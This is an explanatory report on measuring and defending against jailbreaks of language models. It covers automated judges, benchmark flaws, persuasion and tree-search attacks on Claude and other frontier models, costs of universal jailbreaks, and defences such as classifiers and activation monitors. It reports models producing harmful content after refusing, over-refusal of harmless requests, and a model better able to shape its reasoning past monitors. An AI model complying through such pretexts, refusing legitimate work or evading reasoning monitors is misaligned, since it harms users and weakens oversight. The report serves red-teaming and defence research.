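The simplest method is to check the reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A reply that contains none of them counts as a success, even if it is nonsense. Other methods use classifiers trained on labelled replies, general-purpose language models with written grading instructions, or human judges.

Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The test had 200 jailbreak prompts and the replies to them, plus 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

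| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

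The benchmark uses Llama-3-70B because the model did about as well as GPT-4 and its weights are public. A company can change a closed model at any time, which would make older results impossible to reproduce.

Word lists usually overstate how often attacks succeed. When Tan and colleagues scored their GCG attacks on AdvBench requests with a word list instead of GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 62.6% to 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 39.9% to 68.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. They could not use the word list on GPT-OSS-20B because its written reasoning rarely contains the standard phrases.

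Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model was allowed to generate could shift an attack's success rate, as measured by a word list, by up to 30%. This is probably because a longer reply has more room for a phrase on the list.

A language model given grading instructions can also be a poor judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three small models (up to about 7 billion parameters) on 596 replies that people had labelled. When these models flagged a reply as harmful, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. The comparison favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers had used the set these replies came from to validate it, and Gao did not tune the small models' instructions.

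Human ratings are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but they are too slow and expensive for most large tests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 replies, each rated by five people.

### Scoring how useful a reply is

Souly and colleagues first tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They concluded that many judges were rewarding a model for not refusing, even if its answer wouldn't help an attacker. They designed StrongREJECT to measure both whether the model refuses and whether its answer would help an attacker.

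A language model answers three questions about each reply: whether it refuses ($r$ is 1 if so and 0 if not), how specific it is ($s$, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is ($c$, also from 1 to 5). The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Suppose the restaurant's chatbot lists believable ingredients for the soup but no quantities, and the grader gives the answer 3 for specificity and 4 for being convincing. The score is (3 + 4 − 2)/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0. A speech about breaking all the rules that contains no recipe also scores 0 if it gets the lowest mark on both scales. Researchers who need a yes-or-no result often count scores above 0.5 as successes, so the two marks must add up to at least 7.

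Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's scores with human ratings on the same scale from 0 to 1. On average, StrongREJECT's scores were 0.012 higher than the human ratings, compared with 0.013 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.484 for a list of refusal words. The word list's error is partly due to jailbroken models often giving worse answers, which a word list cannot detect.

StrongREJECT measures how useful a reply looks, not whether it is correct, so a confident, detailed reply can score well even if it is wrong. HarmBench ignores correctness by design, and counts faulty code as a success if the model was clearly trying to comply. This definition suits a test of safeguards, because otherwise a model could look safe by being incompetent. Usefulness is a better measure of what an attacker gains, except where the text itself does the harm, as in harassment.

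### The same attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much these choices affect a comparison between attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They scored the results with a refusal word list, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows the average success rate across the three target models.

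| Attack | Word list | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (science-fiction story) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
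| Twenty worked examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation came first under two of the judges and last under the third. The attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translated the replies back into English and kept the best of the four. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies kept from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request. Such a reply doesn't answer the request, but it contains no refusal phrase, so a check for refusal phrases counts it as a success. The classifier did little better. It counted 40 of the 50 replies as successes, and at least 21 of those must have been only translations.

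The classifier gave the science-fiction attack no successes, whereas the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 37.3%, so the classifier was not simply more lenient. The table compares whole scoring procedures, not only the judges, because the judges did not always score the same reply. When an attack produced several replies, the word list counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier saw only the reply that a separate program chose.

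A second experiment varied the number of tries two of the attacks got on Vicuna. With the original settings, the science-fiction attack got one reply per request and succeeded 32% of the time, while rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded 64% of the time. When the researchers gave the science-fiction attack five replies and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, science fiction succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The number of replies does not explain the whole change, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points.

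In a third experiment, they sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. Every request got at least one reply that passed the word list, 80% got one that passed the classifier, and 50% got one that passed under the StrongREJECT instructions. A rough check by hand gave about 42%. None of the requests had succeeded under any judge when sent only once. The 50% under the StrongREJECT instructions was higher than the rate for any of the eight attacks on Llama 2. The best attack reached 30%, but with far fewer replies.

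The study is better evidence about measurement than about which attack is strongest. The three models are small, and two of them date from 2023. The attacks got different numbers of tries, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance. They also did not check Qwen3-30B's scores against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B had written the persuasive prompts and helped guide PAIR, so it was partly scoring attacks it had helped produce. Persuasion's first place under the StrongREJECT instructions is therefore less certain than translation's fall to last place, which the researchers' own reading of the Vicuna replies supports.

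### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look more vulnerable. If $\theta$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\theta+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one model it catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other it catches 76% and miscounts 16%, which gives 46%. Such differences occur in practice. They cite an earlier study whose judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models.

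False alarms also add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes, an attack that never works would still appear to achieve about 39.5% of its goals after 50 independent tries per goal.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in real attacks, using 6,642 replies that people had labelled. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated judges did only slightly better than guessing. These replies were harder to judge than those in an ordinary test, because the study included only replies that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of an ordinary test.

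The same selection does show what happens when an attacker makes many attempts and keeps whatever the judge flags. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. This criticism applies to researchers who run Best-of-N without checking the replies the judge flags. It doesn't apply to Hughes and colleagues, who checked those replies themselves.

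The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. With the 83.5% precision that Gao measured for HarmBench's classifier, a reported success rate of 60% becomes about 50%. This adjusts for false alarms but not for missed successes, and the precision has to be measured on similar replies. Adding more judges may not help much, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong.

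### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and their requests

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, were designed to make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues had found that earlier work used at least nine different test procedures. HarmBench provides 510 harmful behaviours (110 of which involve images), a fixed reply length and a shared classifier. Its first tests covered 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

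JailbreakBench is smaller and focuses more on making results repeatable. It stores the attack prompts and the replies, and ranks attacks and defences on a public leaderboard. It also pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to identify models that look safe because they refuse too much. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's low success rate in their tests mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

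Shared tests do not solve the problem if their requests are poor. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on openly alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would avoid. When they reworded HarmBench's requests without these cues, the average success rate across ten models rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. Low success rates on the original requests may therefore be partly due to models recognising suspicious wording. But the rewording also moved some requests into invented settings, so the new versions may not be quite equivalent to the originals.

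The requests can also be repetitive. By Golchin and Wetter's measure, 16% of HarmBench's requests closely resemble another one, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. In AdvBench, more than 45% are nearly identical, even by a stricter standard. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so a test with many duplicates provides less evidence than an equally large test without them. JailbreakBench's developers checked that each of their requests was distinct, but took 45% of them from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so some may share the same unrealistic style.

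Other collections make models look less safe by including requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one set clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Souly and colleagues avoided this in StrongREJECT's set of 313 requests by including only those that leading models refused when asked directly.

### What to check before trusting a rate

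- **The definition of success:** whether the reply had to be useful or only had to avoid a refusal, and whether the percentage counts goals or attempts.
- **The number of tries:** how many replies each attack could collect, and how often the unchanged request succeeded with the same number of tries and the same settings.
- **The judge:** whether the researchers checked it against people on replies from the same models and attacks, and whether it also helped to build the attack.
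- **The requests:** whether they are distinct, clearly harmful and worded as an attacker might write them.
- **The size of the test:** with 50 requests, chance alone can easily move a rate near 50% by ten percentage points, so small differences mean little.

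## Which single prompts still get through the strongest models, and what stops the rest?

The single prompts that still get through the strongest models of 2026 are mostly readable, are written for one particular request, and present it as part of a legitimate activity. Encodings, ciphers and famous personas almost always fail. Developers combine several defences by training models to resist attacks, letting them reason before answering, and running separate checks on prompts, replies and the model's internal activity. All of these defences can also interfere with harmless requests.

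### Persuasion and tree search against Claude

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The study came out in June 2026, and a later revision added the newest model, Claude Fable 5.1. The requests cover ten areas, including cybersecurity, child safety, copyright and medical advice. An open model that would not refuse wrote the attacks.

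Franco used four kinds of attack. One put each request into six fixed disguises, such as Base64 or a DAN-style persona. Another rewrote the request once with a persuasive pretext, without using any feedback from the target. The other two, PAIR and the tree search TAP, revised their prompts based on the target's replies. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, each a language model from a different company, rated it harmful.

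| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The top row counts attempts, with six disguises for each request. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, so the disguises worked on at most about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The persuasion and tree-search rows count requests, each of which got one rewrite or one whole search. The PAIR row is only a rough guide, because Franco ran that attack on part of the set, and on a smaller part for Fable 5.

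Tree search did best on all three models, but about half of its successes on the two Fable models came in the first of three rounds, before the attacker had any refusals to learn from. Much of its advantage over persuasion may therefore come from trying several versions of a request.

In the published examples, Opus 4.8 went along with a pretext such as security training or advice for worried parents. In about a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco read on Fable 5.1, the model began with a refusal or a warning and then gave the content anyway. In one reply, it declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the abuser's tactics as things to watch out for. A judge that looked only at the opening words would have counted that reply as a refusal.

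The models also had different weak points. When attacks combined persuasion and tree search, Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as phishing and ransomware (26.7% succeeded), which almost never worked on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). A model's average can therefore hide a serious weakness in one area.

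### How reliable is the comparison between the models?

Fable 5.1 looks much easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the two models faced different attackers. Franco used one version of the open model Qwen against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer version against Fable 5.1. A better attacker would persuade Fable 5.1 more often even if it were no weaker than Fable 5.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped every method about equally. Instead, persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded less than twice as often. But writing skill may matter most when the attacker has only one try, because a search can recover from a poor first prompt. Tree search on child-safety requests succeeded only about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, which is stronger evidence because a better attacker would not make a model look safer. Franco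 trusts the direction of the change in persuasion but not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether the attacker caused the change.

The ranking also depends on how many judges have to agree. These rates combine persuasion and tree search:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
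| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is safest under every voting rule, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 when a single judge's vote is enough. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the replies it reviewed, while the most lenient confirmed 66.5%.

Fable 5's low attack success rates partly reflect how often it returned nothing, which counts as a failed attack whatever the cause. It gave an empty reply to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on the three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), but persuasion rates varied more (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%). Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. This comparison is also imperfect, because each model answered a different set of prompts and the ones Fable 5 left unanswered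 may have been the most dangerous.

The true rates could be higher, because the five judges assessed only replies that another model had already flagged. They could be lower in finished products, which have extra filters that the study did not include. Franco checked only small samples of the results by hand.

### Combinations of known techniques

Timm and colleagues, at FAR.AI, tested whether publicly known techniques still work when an attacker combines them. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting the request, such as role-play or a document to complete, and 21 are additions to it, such as a false appeal to authority. The rest are encodings, other transformations and scripted follow-up messages. The testers adapted most of the techniques because companies often block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

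The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The requests asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests in an area, then on 24 more if it worked on at least half, and finally on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

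A quick screen like this discards few good attacks. If each request is an independent test, a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of working on at least four of the first eight, while one that works on 25% has about an 11% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
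| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Both sets worked best on the same models and in the same areas, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

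The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable would spend an estimated $102 to $206 on Grok or $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the area and excluding biology. For Grok in the area of cyberattacks, this second estimate is $206, compared with $24 in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

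Finding nothing in 1,000 random combinations does not mean that no combination works. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them every time would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. So it is unlikely that more than three in every thousand combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so a large number could still work. FAR.AI's minimum cost of $14,200 is based on the same kind of reasoning.

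Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, perhaps partly because of the scoring. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 replies, the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33.3% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% in biology, below the 75% threshold. But the scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the same judges had counted ten of the expert's combinations as universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier version of Grok. Developers have also put particular effort into preventing misuse of biology.

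Many of the combinations were not strictly single prompts, since they could include invented conversation history, a scripted follow-up or a system prompt written by the attacker. Someone using an ordinary chat window has less control, so Grok and Gemini may be harder to jailbreak there. The attacker's extra control also makes it more impressive that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination.

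FAR.AI published the results alongside a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks when someone uses a known or easily found version of the listed techniques. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard. Version 1.0 of the standard, like the test, covers only static attacks.

*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) provides a little evidence on how GPT-5.6 Sol handles an adaptive attack. Four older methods each had a 0% success rate on 50 AdvBench requests. One was PAIR, and the other three fill a long prompt with worked examples, so they are not zero-shot. With only 50 requests, a method with a true success rate of almost 6% would still have no successes about one time in 20. AdvBench requests are also bluntly worded, which makes them easy to recognise.

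Some other recent models have much weaker protection. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open model, 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

Franco reports hundreds of successful attacks on Fable 5 and FAR.AI reports no universal jailbreaks, but they measured different things. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for every request and needed only one of them to work. FAR.AI looked for a single combination that worked on most requests in an area.

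Suppose the restaurant's chatbot guards 100 secret recipes, and five customers each use a different story to get a different recipe. Together, the attacks have succeeded on 5% of the recipes. If each story works for only one recipe, its success rate is 1%, and none of the five is a universal jailbreak.

The studies also covered different subjects. FAR.AI asked only about weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their defences, while many of Franco's requests concerned matters such as harassment or misinformation. Their results agree on cybersecurity, the area both studies covered most directly. Tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of Franco's cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, and persuasion succeeded on none.

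The studies also agree that fixed disguises rarely work on the strongest models. FAR.AI's definition of a static attack also covers one-shot persuasion, which may work better than a fixed disguise because the attacker tailors it to the request. Franco's result for Fable 5.1, a model FAR.AI did not test, is therefore a reason not to dismiss static attacks altogether.

### Models released in autumn 2026

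OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that new training made the model significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests, but does not give success rates for either claim.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For several models released in November, it lists the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

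| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they do not measure how well single prompts work alone. They also cannot be used to judge whether the new models are safer than those FAR.AI tested in July, because they measure the chance of success per attempt, while FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks. Even low rates matter when an attacker keeps trying, since a 1.4% chance per attempt could reach as much as 50% after 50 attempts.

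### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that have got past a model and train it to refuse them or answer safely. They can then reuse those prompts to check that later versions still resist them. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra and also ran new automated attacks against it.

This training works best on attacks that resemble the training examples, and it can make a model overcautious, as happened when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests in the past tense. Developers can limit this by also training on harmless requests that look suspicious, so the model learns to tell the two apart. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of request, which suggests that better training can reduce the trade-off, although the overview does not separate the effect of this training from that of the model's other changes.

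Timm and colleagues also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. Users then couldn't switch off the safety rules by giving the model a new role. This should help against personas and false policy text, but less against persuasion, where the user may not challenge the rules. For example, a customer who claims to be the new head chef is trying to qualify for an exception to the rules.

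### Training on internal representations

Adversarial training teaches a model which replies to give. Another approach changes how the model represents harmful requests internally, in the hope of stopping many attacks without collecting examples of each.

Wertheizer and colleagues developed AnchorRep to stop attacks made on one model from working on another. They compare the model they want to protect with an unchanged second model, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

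$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle\tilde{\mathbf{K}}_1,\tilde{\mathbf{K}}_2\rangle}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{K}}_1\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{K}}_2\rVert}$$

Each $\tilde{\mathbf{K}}$ is a table of how similarly one of the models represents each pair of prompts, adjusted so that its average is zero. The measure is 1 if the two models have the same pattern of similarities and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated. The training lowers this measure for harmful prompts by changing a small set of added weights. It also pushes the model towards refusing harmful prompts and keeps its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

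The training used only 30 harmful prompts and no attacks. Afterwards, gibberish suffixes made on other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five models tested. On Mistral-7B, the rate had been about 36% before the training. The protection was weaker when an attacker searched against the protected model directly. On Llama-3-8B, tree search still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50%. Readable rewording can change what a request seems to mean, so it may avoid the part of the model that the training altered.

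Methods of this kind can badly damage ordinary replies. When Wertheizer and colleagues tested an earlier one, Circuit Breakers, on Llama-3-8B, it turned 77% of the replies to harmless requests into gibberish. This damage would not show up in a test that counts only refusals. Another method made Mistral-7B refuse 17.6 percentage points more of the requests in OR-Bench, which are harmless but sound dangerous. AnchorRep raised these refusals by at most 7.7 points and caused no garbling in the same test. However, it raised Vicuna's refusals by 12.8 points on a different set of harmless questions.

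All five models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. The results show that the method can work, but not how much it would add to the safeguards of a model such as Fable 5.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it replies has a chance to detect that a story is only a pretext and to check the request against its rules. Reasoning may also weaken attacks that target the opening words of the reply, because the model can assess the request before the visible answer begins.

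In Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning lowered the success rate of single prompts by less than a third. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting and still found 63 universal jailbreaks by random search. The smaller models in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study also used reasoning, but persuasion raised their compliance.

The extra steps make replies slower and more expensive. They could either reduce or increase wrongful refusals. A model may use them to work out that a frightening question comes from a nurse or a novelist, or it may wrongly conclude that a harmless question is dangerous.

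Companies can also have a separate program read the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan even if the final answer is encoded or translated. This works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so these checks may become less reliable.

### Input and output classifiers

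An input classifier is a separate program that reads the prompt and estimates whether it is an attack. An output classifier reads the reply, either as the model writes it or before the user sees it. Unlike a perplexity filter, both are designed to recognise harmful meaning.

Checking the chatbot's reply helps against disguised requests. The customer's story about a new head chef may look innocent, but if it works, the reply still has to contain the soup recipe. An attacker can get around this check by asking for the reply in code or in a form the classifier does not recognise. Timm and colleagues therefore advise companies to make filters that can read common encodings, structured data and text in images.

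*SoK*, the survey of attacks and defences, compared many defences on an AI agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average. Prompt Guard, an input classifier, lowered this to 0%, and having a model paraphrase the prompt lowered it to 0.67%. Another defence, ICD, stopped every GCG suffix and every cipher, but attacks from the genetic search AutoDAN still succeeded 66% of the time, a weakness that testing only on gibberish suffixes would have missed.

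Prompt Guard's result may also not generalise. A classifier of the same name was far less effective in Luo and Han's tests, and automated search has defeated classifiers that companies had deployed.

Wrongly blocked requests are a particular problem for classifiers because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks but also flags 0.5% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it flags 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless messages, so about 98% of the messages it flags are harmless. A company that blocks every flagged message will turn away far more ordinary users than attackers. It could instead use a fast classifier to decide which messages need a slower, more careful check.

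### Activation monitoring

A monitor can also read the model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number in an activation a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}+b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless text. If the score is too high, the system can stop the reply or send it for another check. The model already calculates $\mathbf{x}$ as it runs, so scoring it adds little computation.

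Timm and colleagues argue that such monitors can be harder to fool than a text filter because they draw on the model's understanding of its reply. To give a useful answer to a request in cipher, the model has to work out what the request means, which the monitor may be able to detect. Zhang and colleagues' success at detecting harmful answers from activations supports this. In *SoK*'s comparison, JBShield, which checks activations for signs of jailbreaks, lowered the average attack success rate from 34.00% to 3.56%.

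The false alarm rate depends heavily on the harmless text used to set the threshold, as it did for Sheta and colleagues' gradient-based detector. These monitors also mainly help companies that host their own models, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the monitor out.

### Several layers together

Using several defences lets one catch what another misses. If layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks and wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of harmless requests, and the layers make their mistakes independently, the overall rates are

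$$M=\prod_i m_i,\qquad F=1-\prod_i(1-f_i)$$

If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, and their errors were independent, 0.1% of attacks would get through and about 3% of harmless requests would be blocked. The real miss rate would be higher because the same attack can fool several layers. A convincing story about medical research, for example, might fool the model and both classifiers. Layers that check different things, such as the prompt, the reply and the activations, are less likely to share a weakness than three classifiers that check the same text.

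The evidence that layered defences work comes mostly from complete systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk Davies gave not long after the release of GPT-5, described two years of attacks by the UK's AI Security Institute. The team had broken every model it tested, but one took about 10 minutes with a public technique, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies attributed the gains mainly to companies' work on classifiers and robustness training rather than to greater capability, because more capable models were only slightly more robust in a large public competition.

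That effort has been narrow. Davies' team needed about five hours to get one model to help misuse biology, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Timm and colleagues likewise credit their strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. But they tested each system as a whole, so they can't tell which layer stopped an attack.

Applying the strictest checks to only a few subjects affects fewer ordinary users, but it hinders people who work in those fields. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Companies can reduce this problem by being stricter with some users than others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from accounts it has flagged as potentially high-risk,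 which lets it be less strict with everyone else.

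## How much harm can a successful prompt do?

The harm depends on what the reply lets an attacker do that they could not do before, which is often very little. If the customer gets the soup recipe, the chatbot has broken its rules, but the restaurant loses nothing if the recipe is already in its published cookbook or if the chatbot made up the quantities. The loss is serious if the recipe is both correct and secret, and worse if the same trick works on all the restaurant's other recipes.

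### Breaking a rule and helping an attacker

An attack success rate measures how often a model's replies break the developer's policy, but not how much new ability an attacker gains, which researchers call uplift.

A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge or skill that the model lacks, so the same prompt is more dangerous on a stronger model. The answer also helps the attacker only if it is correct or the attacker can tell which parts are. Novices, who have the most to gain from expert instructions, are also the least able to spot mistakes in them.

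A successful prompt gives an attacker little uplift when the same help was available from a search engine, a textbook or a weaker model. For example, anyone who had seen *The Godfather Part II* could have written most of the crime guide that Das and colleagues got from GPT-4. This reasoning doesn't apply when the output is itself the harm, as with a threatening message or a sexual image of a real person.

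An attack that works on many requests is also worse than one that works on a single request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three levels. A minor jailbreak gets through only requests that are probably harmless but that the company's filters block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Most serious crimes take several steps, so an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need another one for the next step. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

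### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. A model that has to decode a cipher, play a character and reply in an odd format has more chances to go wrong. Researchers call the loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If $A_0$ is a model's accuracy on a set of questions asked normally, and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the same questions asked through a jailbreak, then

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

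For example, if a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% through a cipher, the tax is 25%. Researchers usually measure it with harmless questions, because these have known answers and the model will answer them without a jailbreak.

The tax varies widely between attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues of eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax was near zero for many-shot jailbreaking but over 90% for rewriting methods such as PAIR and TAP. Rewriting probably incurs such a high tax because it can change the question, and a correct answer to a different question doesn't help the attacker.

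Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models in May 2026. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. The models answered questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks in biology and related sciences. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking, five of which used a single message, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

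Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it reasoned at maximum effort.

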